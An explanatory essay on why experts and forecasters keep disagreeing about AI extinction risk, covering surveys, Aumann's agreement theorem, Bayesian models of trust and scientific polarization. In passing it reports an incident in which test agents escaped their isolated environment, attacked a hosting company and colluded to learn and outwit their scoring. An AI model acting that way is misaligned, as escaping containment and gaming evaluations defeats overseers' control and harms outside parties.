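# Why expert disagreement about AI risk persists despite exchanges of technical evidence

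## The dispute and the concepts needed to describe it

Researchers, forecasters and company staff disagree about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. A *concerned expert* puts a substantial probability on such a catastrophe. A *sceptic* is an expert or skilled forecaster who puts a very low probability on it but may still worry a good deal about other harms from AI.

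Estimates of the risk differ widely. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would be a disaster. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 50%, according to Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* Superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, put the chance by 2100 at 0.38% in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI specialists gave 3% on average, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. Soares's figure is more than 130 times the superforecasters', and it covers a shorter period. Ignorance of the other side's case does not easily explain the gap, because the tournament's participants argued with one another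 at length and still finished far apart.

### Opinion in late 2026

Events in 2026 gave both sides new material but did not settle their dispute. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That week Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of deep learning, told the BBC that he thought 10% was a reasonable figure for the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

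Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, and he is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI risk. In Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), published on 1 October, he says he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he blames the summer's incidents on leaky test environments and poor oversight. A month later, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI argued that superintelligent AI built with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong".

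The largest recent set of expert estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It gathered its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), Portfolio's Hungarian account of the results, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. On the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

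The spread of answers matters more here than the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that the quartiles were 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the respondents answered 1% or below and another quarter answered 25% or above. Hanania's conclusion that the field "can't agree on anything" is a little strong, but a 25-fold range across the middle half of respondents is large. Only about one in ten of the researchers replied, and they did so well before the events of 2026. The question also covered disempowerment as well as death, so Scher's gloss on TVW, that the median researcher sees a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", is incomplete.

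The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer figures, from May and June 2026. The institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median forecast was 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower threshold than extinction, so the panel seems less worried than the AI Impacts respondents, although its question leaves out disempowerment without mass death.

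Other groups give different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject had a median estimate near 50% before the event began, and attributes the difference from the researchers' 2023 median partly to self-selection and changed wording. In November the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, in Gothenburg, gave 60–80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and still others said that nobody knows enough to give an estimate.

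Some of the spread in estimates is only apparent, because people answer different questions. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts the chance of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone who accepts that figure, but thinks regulation is as likely as not and expects it to remove the danger, would give an unconditional estimate of 35% without disagreeing with Williams about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that writers on both sides use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. It also distinguishes disasters caused by accidents and misuse, such as an engineered pathogen, from those caused by AI systems that pursue goals contrary to human interests. A person can take one of these risks seriously and dismiss the other. Loose wording cannot explain all of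 the spread, though, because the survey asked everybody the same question and the middle half of the answers still ranged from 1% to 25%.

### Concern and access are different things

The split between concerned experts and sceptics is different from the split between insiders and outside critics, though the two are easily confused. An *insider* works at an AI developer, or with its non-public models and data. An *outside critic* lacks that access and disputes insiders' claims as too alarming or too reassuring.

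Many insiders are worried. Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports in a note that he puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and it is also the source for Williams's figure. But LeCun is an insider too. He was chief AI scientist at Meta for years and now has his own AI company, AMI Labs. Nick Clegg, a former politician rather than a scientist, voiced doubts about speculative predictions of AI's capabilities while he was Meta's president of global affairs, as Swoboda and colleagues note.

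Opinion outside the companies is just as sharply divided. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that people need not fear extinction by 2030, but that AI already does harm. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Scher and Soares are also outsiders, but they think the companies take the risk too lightly. Scher objects that the field is trying to build something it does not know how to build safely. On that view, a company that keeps building it is too reassuring, even if its public statements are grave.

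Access is also a matter of degree. LeCun knows how a large AI laboratory works, but his career gives him no access to OpenAI's internal records of the July attack, so he is closer to an outside critic on that incident.

It is hard to say whether insiders as a group worry more than outsiders. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that broadly agrees with Coxon, has published interviews with twelve current and former laboratory employees, several of whom speak openly of extinction. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found them through its own contacts and concedes that members of safety teams are over-represented. By contrast, the AI Impacts survey probably includes too few employees of frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its addresses.

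The distinction affects which remedy could work. An outside critic may doubt a laboratory's claim only because they lack the data, in which case access could settle the disagreement. A sceptic inside a laboratory already has data but doubts what concerned colleagues infer from it, so giving more people access would not resolve that disagreement.

### Evidence, and evidence about whom to believe

*First-order evidence* bears directly on the question, as dark clouds do on whether it will rain. An example for AI is the July attack, which the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to SMARTmania, some 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it.

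*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how reliable a person's evidence or reasoning is. A cook who finds the soup bland and then remembers that she has a cold has reason to trust her taste less, even though she has learned nothing new about the soup. In her Palisade interview, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, discussing whether warnings about AI are marketing, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Her salary may affect how much weight her word deserves, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Disagreement can also be higher-order evidence, since a competent person who reaches a different answer gives one some reason to recheck one's own. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) lists higher-order evidence among the benefits of disagreement.

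*Higher-order trust* is how much a person relies on given sources, authorities and methods when deciding what a piece of evidence shows. For example, two buyers can read the same surveyor's report on a house and come away with different beliefs about the roof, because one trusts the report and the other distrusts it after noticing that the seller chose the surveyor.

The AI Impacts survey can divide readers in the same way. How much weight they give its median of 10% depends on whether they think machine-learning researchers have real insight into the long-run effects of their field. Readers who think researchers have none will learn what researchers believe but very little about the risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its method. Her argument is about how far to trust the survey, and readers who accepted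 it would interpret the same 10% differently.

Two people are *epistemic peers* on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally competent to judge it. For example, two equally skilled bookkeepers who add up the same column are peers about the total. Hinton and LeCun are plausibly peers about how neural networks learn. They are less clearly peers about the risk of human extinction from AI, because judging that risk also requires knowledge of security, politics and forecasting, and a Turing Award is not evidence of expertise in those fields.

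A *deep disagreement* extends to people's standards for judging evidence. Suppose one person believes in a herbal remedy because it has always worked in her family, and her brother will count only controlled trials. Another trial will not settle their argument, because she never accepted trials as the test. The Nordic poll may contain a deep disagreement. The Chalmers professors think that present knowledge supports an estimate of 60–80%, while the researchers who declined to answer think it supports no estimate at all, so they differ over what could justify a number. One poll cannot show how much of the wider dispute is deep in this sense, and a sceptic and a concerned expert who share their standards may still weigh a particular experiment differently.

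### What a peer's dissent requires

Philosophers have two standard answers to what people should do when a peer disagrees with them. According to *conciliationism*, which David Christensen has prominently defended, each party should give the other's opinion at least some weight and so become less confident. In its strongest form, both opinions get equal weight and the parties should meet in the middle. Where the middle lies depends on the scale. If two researchers are at the lower and upper quartiles of the AI Impacts survey, 1% and 25%, the plain average of their estimates is 13%. Averaging on a logarithmic scale of odds, which treats a move from 1% to 2% as a large one, gives about 5.5%. On either scale, both researchers should change their estimates considerably.

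One known difficulty with conciliationism is that most philosophers reject it, so by its own standard its defenders should hold it less firmly. Another is that when a person adjusts to peers one at a time, the result depends on the order. A person at 20% who splits the difference with a peer at 10% and then with one at 2% ends at 8.5%; in the reverse order she ends at 10.5%. The number of people who hold a view can also mislead if they all got it from the same source. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the survey's question and warns that their answers probably echo published expert polls. Their agreement with the researchers therefore adds little evidence.

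On the *steadfast view*, a person may keep her belief when a peer disagrees. One defence is that each of us has to reason from our own point of view, and that trusting our own judgement is not arbitrary, even if an onlooker would see two equally qualified people. Another is that the same evidence may permit more than one reasonable conclusion, in which case disagreement between peers need not mean that either has made a mistake.

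Conciliationism's demand to move towards the other side applies in full only if the other side consists of peers, which is why higher-order trust matters in the AI dispute. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" and that effective altruists in the laboratories suffer from "paranoia". (Effective altruism is a philosophical movement that pays much attention to risks from AI.) Anyone who believes that can accept conciliationism without changing their estimate of the risk. Concerned experts can likewise discount sceptics' views on the ground that sceptics have not done the reading.

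### What it means for the disagreement to persist

Sometimes that charge is fair. In January 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation about extinction risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, but it never appeared. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) suspects that this was mainly because his own case was weak. He describes the debate as layers: the objections that occur to everyone, the stock replies to them, the replies to those replies, and so on. His own arguments had gone little beyond the first layer. He now takes the risk more seriously, though he remains very uncertain.

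A conversation like that one tells us little about stubborn disagreement, because one party had not yet heard the other's answers. Disagreement persists, in the sense that needs explaining, when stated probabilities fail to converge after both sides have taken in each other's arguments, which requires more than reading the same paper. The rise in the survey median from 5% to 10% does not show convergence, since a whole field can grow more worried while its members stay as far apart as before. The 2022 tournament is closer to the right test, and 80,000 Hours describes the tournament's groups as showing little convergence after extensive debate.

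Distrust is one of several possible explanations. For example, formal models show that careful people acting in good faith can draw different conclusions from the same data. The questions are therefore where concerned experts and sceptics place their trust differently, whether those differences explain why the disagreement persists better than rival accounts do, and which procedures might help. Possible procedures include *adversarial collaboration*, a joint study by opponents who agree beforehand on what would count as evidence, and inspection by a third party whom both sides trust.

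## How the same evidence can leave two careful people apart

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that, under some conditions, careful people cannot go on disagreeing. A person's *prior* is the probability she gives a claim before she sees some evidence, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. If two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if each person has seen evidence that the other has not.

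Two people have *common knowledge* of a fact when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Two people who see a glass fall, and see each other seeing it, have common knowledge that it fell.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that one person's posterior is one half. Then her posterior is one half in every situation that public information leaves possible, so its average across those situations is also one half. That average is the probability the shared prior gives the event, given everything that is public. By the same reasoning, if the other person's posterior is also common knowledge, it must equal that probability.

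Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. The exchange is harder if each makes several tosses and neither knows how many the other made. An estimate of 2/3 could then come from one head in one toss or three heads in four, so neither can tell how much evidence the other has, and each may be inclined to favour her own tosses. But if they keep revising and announcing their estimates, they must end up at the same one. An AI researcher's forecast of 10% is more like the harder case, because it may be based on anything from a minute's thought to ten years of it.

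### Which conditions AI experts fail

It takes some inference to say where AI experts fall short of these conditions, but they probably fail at least two.

Two experts are unlikely to have a common prior. Aumann cites John Harsanyi, who argued that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. If Harsanyi was right, experts could in principle trade all their information and agree. In practice, each expert has gathered that information over a whole working life, and much of it is hard to put into words. There is also no record of past extinctions caused by AI that could bring different priors closer together.

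Their estimates are probably not common knowledge either, although many of them are public. Two people can make their posteriors common knowledge by telling each other, but Aumann adds that they must trust each other. LeCun's remark that people in AI safety usually have an agenda to push expresses the kind of distrust that prevents this, because a listener who believes it can't assume that an announced estimate is the speaker's real posterior. People may also respect each other's acumen but suspect each other of systematic bias, which Aumann concedes could keep them from agreeing.

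The proof also relies on assumptions that its usual statement leaves out, four of which Lederman (2015) lists in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. It must be common knowledge between the two people that they share a prior, that each of them updates on it by the standard rule, that whoever knows something knows that she knows it, and that they update only on truths. If any one of these assumptions is weakened in a natural way, the disagreement can survive. The assumption about truths looks especially doubtful in the AI dispute, where each side thinks the other has accepted some false reports.

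When the conditions fail, two people are no longer guaranteed to agree. A calculation is more useful for showing how far apart they will end up, and why.

### Ann, Bob and the laboratory's report

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory reports that one of its AI systems behaved dangerously in a test. Let H be the claim that systems of this kind pursue harmful goals. A reliable source would issue such a report with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false. An unreliable source would issue it with probability 0.8 whether or not H is true, perhaps because alarming results attract attention. Its report is therefore not evidence for or against H.

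Ann and Bob agree on all of that. But Ann initially gives H a 25% probability and is 90% confident that the laboratory is reliable, while Bob initially gives H a 1% probability and is 10% confident that the laboratory is reliable.

Ann calculates that the report had a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89 if H is true and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17 if H is false. The report was about 5.2 times as likely if H is true, so by Bayes' rule she multiplies her odds on H by that factor. This raises them from 1:3 to about 1.75:1, or 64%. Bob does the same calculation with his own level of trust and gets 0.81 and 0.73. He multiplies his odds by only 1.11, which raises his probability for H from 1% to 1.1%.

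| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in H before the report | 25% | 1% |
| Trust in the laboratory before | 90% | 10% |
| Probability of the report if H is true | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the report if H is false | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Factor by which the odds on H rise | 5.2 | 1.11 |
| Belief in H after the report | 64% | 1.1% |
| Trust in the laboratory after | 77% | 1.5% |

They began 24 percentage points apart and finish about 62 points apart, after reading the same report and reasoning correctly about it.

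Odds show the effect of Ann and Bob's different trust more fairly than percentage points do. If both had trusted the laboratory completely, each would have multiplied their odds by 9, and they would have finished at 75% and 8.3%, an even wider gap in points. Ann's odds on H would still have been 33 times Bob's, as they were at the start. Their different levels of trust raised that ratio to about 156.

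If Bob had shared Ann's trust but kept his own prior, he would have gone from 1% to 5%. If he had shared her prior but kept his own trust, he would have gone from 25% to 27%. So his distrust explains why he barely moves, and his prior explains why he would still be far below Ann even if he shared her trust.

Distrust has the greatest effect over a long series of reports. Suppose the laboratory runs one independent test after another and reports danger every time. If Bob trusted it completely, he would pass 50% after three reports. With his actual doubts, he is at 1.4% after ten reports and needs 58 to pass 50%.

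An onlooker who assumes the laboratory is reliable would think Bob is breaking Bayes' rule. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that people like him, who do not completely trust the information they receive but are otherwise normal Bayesians, behave like Bayesians who are unsure what process produced that information.

The example also works in reverse. Carla thinks H is 60% likely when she reads a laboratory's report that its system behaved safely. She is 90% sure that the laboratory publishes reassuring results four times out of five, whatever it finds. The report lowers her estimate of H to about 57%.

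### Why a surprising report costs its source credit

Ann and Bob both trust the laboratory less after the report because they think an unreliable source was more likely to issue it than a reliable one. An unreliable source would have issued it with probability 0.8. The probability for a reliable source depends on whether H is true. Ann thinks H is 25% likely, so she puts that probability at 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and her trust drops from 90% to 77%. Bob thinks H is so unlikely that he puts the same probability at only about 0.11, and his trust drops from 10% to 1.5%.

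A person can lose trust in a source this way without being surprised by its report. Bob gave the report a 73% chance in advance because he expected the laboratory to raise the alarm in any case. He trusts the laboratory less afterward because a reliable source would have been unlikely to issue that report.

A low prior can therefore produce distrust by itself. If Bob had begun with Ann's 90% trust but kept his own view of H, this one report would have cut his trust to 55%. This complicates any attempt to explain the AI dispute by trust, because a sceptic's distrust of a laboratory may be as much an effect of his opinion about AI as a cause of it, and an observer who sees both cannot tell which came first.

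*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) gives an example of the same effect. Nuclear residue at one site may be strong evidence that a country has a covert weapons programme, and residue at three sites would probably seem conclusive. But inspectors who found residue everywhere in the country would start to suspect their instruments or the local geology, rather than conclude that every building housed a nuclear facility.

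Ann's estimate could move the same way. Suppose an unreliable source would report danger with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8. The first report still raises her estimate to 62%, and the next few raise it further. After a hundred in a row, however, it is back down to about 26%, because by then she is almost certain that this laboratory reports danger whatever the facts are.

### Disagreement that outlasts the evidence

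More evidence does not always bring people to agreement. The statistician Leonard Savage held that a Bayesian who does not rule out the truth will eventually learn it if she keeps receiving informative signals, so two such people will eventually agree. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this depends on both people knowing exactly how the signals relate to the truth. They take any model in which people end up agreeing and construct a version with a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty about what the signals mean, in which a substantial disagreement remains for ever.

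In these models, both people learn from the endless data how often each signal occurs, and they agree on the frequency. They cannot settle what it shows. Each can be nearly certain that he will discover the truth and that the other will not. Laboratories and their critics could likewise agree on how often AI systems deceive their operators in tests, and still disagree on whether that frequency indicates harmful goals or a badly designed test.

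The result depends on the shape of the uncertainty. A little uncertainty can keep people apart if they treat extreme possibilities as rare but not absurdly rare. If the probability of extremes falls very fast, as in a bell curve, a little uncertainty does not prevent agreement. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that two people with only slight uncertainty will hold similar views for long stretches before they finally separate. The theorem does not explain the present disagreement among AI experts, because they were far apart from the start and have seen a few years of incidents, not an infinite sequence. But it does undermine the assumption that waiting for more data is bound to end their disagreement.

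### When two people should move in opposite directions

Ann and Bob both moved upwards, which Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) call *parallel updating* in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. The paper asks when the same data should move two people in opposite directions. For example, two people might glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. If one believes Smith is playing white and the other believes Jones is, they will draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player, though neither has reasoned badly.

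If the data depend only on the disputed claim, and two people agree on how, they must update their beliefs in the same direction, whatever their priors. They can update in opposite directions if another factor also affects the data and they have different expectations about that factor. When Jern and colleagues assigned the probabilities for such cases at random, beliefs moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials, so the effect does not require contrived numbers.

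The laboratory's reliability also matters in Bob's case, but he thinks a report from an unreliable source is no evidence for or against H, so the report could not lower his confidence in H. It would lower his confidence if he believed that laboratories publicise scares mainly when their systems are harmless.

In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and both groups became surer of their own view. This looked like plain bias, but Jern and colleagues argue that it could also result from reasonable inference. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the penalty deters crime, is also 80% sure that most experts think otherwise, and believes that researchers tend to find what they expect. She then has a reason to attribute the contrary study to the researchers' bias. Under the probabilities that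 Jern and colleagues assume, her confidence that the penalty deters crime rises from 80% to about 88%, while the confidence of an opponent with the reverse opinions falls from 20% to about 12%. They do not claim that the participants reasoned this way, only that the results do not rule it out.

Jern and colleagues also discuss a 1991 experiment that is closer to the AI case. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents became more certain that it was not. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns and judged the system safe because this one was contained, while the opponents took any breakdown as a sign of danger. A similar difference may explain the conflicting readings of the July attack on Hugging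 Face, which LeCun attributed to leaky test environments. The parallel is not exact, because OpenAI's agents did get out of those environments.

Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason this way by asking 417 people online which of two classes of disease a patient had. Everyone saw a chart of how common each disease was and then two contradictory test results. In one group, the chart gave participants good reason to dismiss one of the results and so become more certain of their first diagnosis. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% of that group became more certain, compared with 22% of a control group. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain, although more people still became more certain than in the control group. So background beliefs shifted people's reactions in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but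 many people did not follow the rule. The participants were also laypeople judging imaginary diseases, with no reputation at stake.

### Communities that discount dissenters

So far each person has judged a source partly by what it reported. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) examines what happens to a community when researchers judge a colleague's data by how far her beliefs are from their own. O'Connor and Weatherall had in mind the long dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which doctors on both sides want to help patients and read the same articles. One camp considers the other quacks, and the other believes its critics have been bought by industry.

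In one simulation, between 2 and 20 scientists choose between treatment A, which succeeds half the time, and treatment B, which is somewhat better. Each starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. Those who favour B try it, while those who favour A learn nothing new from using it, and all the scientists see each other's results. If they fully trust all the data, the group always reaches a consensus, usually that B is better.

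O'Connor and Weatherall then add distrust. Each scientist discounts a colleague's results in proportion to the distance between their beliefs, multiplied by a number m that sets how quickly trust falls as that distance grows. When the distance times m reaches 1, she ignores the colleague's results. Across all the settings they tried, half the runs ended in a permanent split, 40% in a correct consensus and 10% in a false one. They warn against taking the percentages seriously because they depend on the choice of settings, but permanent splits appeared reliably.

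Two people's beliefs can move further apart even while both move towards the truth. In one illustration, two scientists start with confidence levels of 0.6 and 0.3 in B, the right answer. Good results for B raise these to 0.88 and 0.45. Both scientists are now closer to the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, and the more doubtful one trusts the other less than before.

A permanent split requires that some people ignore others completely. If m is 1 or less, everyone retains at least a little influence and the group eventually reaches consensus, though at m = 1 this takes two or three times as long as it would without distrust. This result, taken literally, makes the AI dispute look less hopeless than one might expect. The researchers at the lower and upper quartiles of the AI Impacts survey, at 1% and 25%, are only 0.24 apart. They would ignore each other only if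 m were above 4, and O'Connor and Weatherall tried values only up to 3. However, nobody has measured m for AI researchers, and the people who hold these estimates may feel much further apart than the simple difference suggests.

The model also assumes that treatment B is better and that the shared data are unbiased, so distrust can only do harm. AI experts are divided over whether to take the laboratories' evidence, or their critics', at face value. That question is still open, and a community that distrusted bad evidence would be better off. O'Connor and Weatherall call their rule justifiable because scientists have to judge one another's reliability somehow, but they do not claim that it is rational for an individual to follow it.

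In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), scientists who want to agree with their neighbours may also split into lasting camps. The paper calls this a "how-possibly" result, meaning that the mechanism could produce polarization but has not been shown to do so in any actual case. It adds that the different mechanisms suggest almost completely different remedies. Better data from a trusted source might help if AI experts disagree because they distrust each other's data, but it might not if they are conforming to their colleagues' views.

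The distrust can also spread from one subject to others. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends this line of work by examining how people who are all trying to learn the truth can become polarized on several questions at once, with their beliefs on one question lining up with their beliefs on the others. Such a process might help explain why opinions on extinction so often go together with opinions on regulation or effective altruism, even though these subjects are logically separate.

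### Echo chambers

Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two ways a group can become cut off from other views. In an *epistemic bubble*, members don't hear the other side, often by accident. In an *echo chamber*, members may hear the other side constantly but have learned to distrust anyone outside the group. Hearing opposing arguments can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber.

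This can happen because members often expect the criticism. Nguyen borrows the philosopher Endre Begby's term *evidential preemption* for cases where a leader tells followers in advance what outsiders will say. When outsiders then say it, their words have no effect, and the followers have a new reason to trust the leader who predicted them. Bob's case works the same way, but without a leader. He expected the laboratory to raise the alarm whatever it found, and now that it has, he trusts it less.

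Both sides of the AI dispute can make predictions like this. Someone who believes companies talk about danger to make their products seem powerful will take each new warning as confirmation, and someone who believes companies play down danger to avoid regulation will take each new reassurance the same way. A person who held both beliefs would have a reason to dismiss anything a company said about danger.

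Neither side seems to be an echo chamber as Nguyen defines the term. His definition requires a group that gives its own members high credibility and outsiders very little, and that makes agreement on core beliefs a condition of membership. He also thinks that people usually build or maintain echo chambers deliberately, as a means of power. Concerned experts and sceptics publish in the same journals, and at least one laboratory researcher, Mary Phuong, invited her viewers to be suspicious of her, which is the opposite of what the leader of an echo chamber would do. The 2022 tournament is also evidence against the two sides living in separate bubbles, because participants heard the other side's case.

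Nguyen writes that once members of echo chambers have the discrediting beliefs, their conduct is "surprisingly close to rational". Nobody can check most evidence personally, and even a climatologist who analyses an ice core relies on chemists, statisticians and the people who wrote her software. Distrusting a whole class of sources is sometimes correct, and an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most of what he heard. But a person cannot always tell whether her own distrust is justified.

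He also warns about agreement within a group. If I choose my advisers because they believe in a certain diet, their agreement about it should not make me more confident, even if each of them reached the belief independently. For the same reason, an AI safety team that hires people who already worry about AI should discount its members' agreement, and so should a circle of sceptics that forms because its members find the worry silly.

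### Disagreement about the standards themselves

Ann and Bob accept the same rule for updating and agree on what reliable and unreliable sources would report, so Bob could say exactly what sort of record would raise his trust. Theirs is therefore not a "deep disagreement", a term the philosopher Robert Fogelin introduced in 1985 for disputes between people with less common ground. Fogelin thought that ordinary argument depends on shared background beliefs and shared ways of settling a question. When a dispute comes from a clash between these background commitments, offering more reasons does not help, because the parties disagree about what counts as a good reason. They need not be stubborn or careless, and they may still persuade one another, but not by argument in the usual sense.

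Fogelin's view may be too pessimistic, since people who disagree about one standard usually share others. Even if Bob thought laboratory tests were worthless and Ann thought they were the best evidence available, both might accept that a method deserves some credit if it has predicted real incidents. They could then check whether laboratory tests have predicted any.

In *Disagreement and Deep Disagreement*, Barker (2019) applies his "Higher-Order Trust" approach to both ordinary and deep disagreements. On this approach, a peer's disagreement gives me higher-order evidence about the practices that led to my belief, and whether I should revise the belief depends on whether I can still trust those practices. Barker means a kind of self-trust, and he argues that an "affective" form of it, which is a matter of feeling, can be available in both kinds of disagreement. A person may reasonably keep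 their belief if they have this trust, but should otherwise move towards the other side's view.

Barker means trust in one's own methods, whereas Bob distrusts a laboratory, but the two are connected in practice. A sceptic who relies on base rates because he trusts his own way of forecasting will therefore think less of a colleague who relies on theoretical argument. Self-trust does little to settle who is right, though, because Ann, Bob and a crank may all trust their own methods equally.

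### Is it reasonable to stay apart?

Christensen's conciliationism includes the *independence principle*, under which I must set aside the reasoning behind my own opinion on the disputed question when I decide how much weight a dissenter's opinion deserves. If two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers, neither may argue that the other must have made a mistake because her answer is wrong. She needs a separate reason, such as the other friend having drunk four glasses of wine.

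Under this principle, a sceptic cannot treat concerned experts as less reliable than himself just because they expect an AI catastrophe, but he can if their forecasts on other subjects have turned out badly. Likewise, concerned experts cannot conclude that a sceptic has failed to understand the arguments just because he is still a sceptic.

If Ann and Bob follow the principle and agree, from the laboratory's record on unrelated matters, to put its reliability at 50%, the report raises Ann's estimate from 25% to 39% and Bob's from 1% to 1.9%. Ann's odds remain 33 times Bob's instead of growing to 156 times. Independence would prevent distrust from widening the gap, but the gap from their different priors would remain.

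However, the principle is hard to reconcile with the calculation that lowered Bob's trust in the laboratory. He trusted it less partly because he thinks H is unlikely, and H is the question in dispute. Defenders of the steadfast view will say he was right to do so. If an inspector's detector registers nuclear residue in every kitchen, her knowledge of kitchens is her best evidence that the detector is broken, and she would lose that evidence if she set her knowledge aside to judge the detector fairly. On this view, someone who has weighed the evidence correctly may treat their conclusion as a reason to think that a dissenter has made a mistake.

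To decide whether Hinton or LeCun is the better judge of extinction risk, one has to know which kinds of expertise matter most, and the two sides disagree about that too. In a dispute this wide, if Ann and Bob set all such questions aside, they may have too little left to judge each other by, and then they could not use independence to determine whether they are peers.

Another worry about conciliation is that anyone who gives equal weight to dissenting peers will have to suspend judgement on most controversial subjects. In *On Behalf of Controversial View Agnosticism*, Carter accepts a version of that conclusion, chiefly because disagreement among experts suggests either that the evidence is poor or that people are poor at assessing it. But he thinks that a person who gives up a belief may still keep a suspicion, an attitude that tolerates a greater risk of error. A concerned expert could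 then suspect that AI will end in catastrophe, and a sceptic could suspect that it will not, without either claiming to have settled the matter. This would make the dispute less heated, but a government would still have to decide which suspicion to act on.

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, raises a different objection to the models. A standard Bayesian's present opinion must equal the average of the opinions she expects to have later, weighted by their probability. Before the report, Ann gives a 35% chance to an alarming result, which would take her to 64%, and a 65% chance to a reassuring one, which would take her to about 4%. The weighted average is 25%, her present estimate, so she cannot expect in advance to end up higher. Real people often can predict which way they will drift, and Dorst argues that neither differences in background belief nor differences in trust make such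 drift rational on the standard assumptions. His own explanation is that evidence is often ambiguous, so the rational response to it is not obvious. Ann and Bob's example would therefore not defend a sceptic who could tell before a debate that he would leave it more sceptical, though he would break no rule if he merely expected to stay where he was because he thought little of the other side's evidence.

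The most serious objection to Bob's reasoning is that his distrust reinforces itself. The laboratory's first alarming report multiplied his odds on H by 1.11, but it also lowered his trust in the laboratory, so a second would multiply them by only 1.03. A reassuring report would have raised his trust from 10% to 33%. Bob therefore trusts the laboratory more when it agrees with him and less when it reports bad news. Ann is open to a similar objection on a smaller scale, because the more probable she thinks H is, the more reliable an alarming report makes its source look. If the laboratory is unreliable, she has gone from 25% to 64% without any real evidence.

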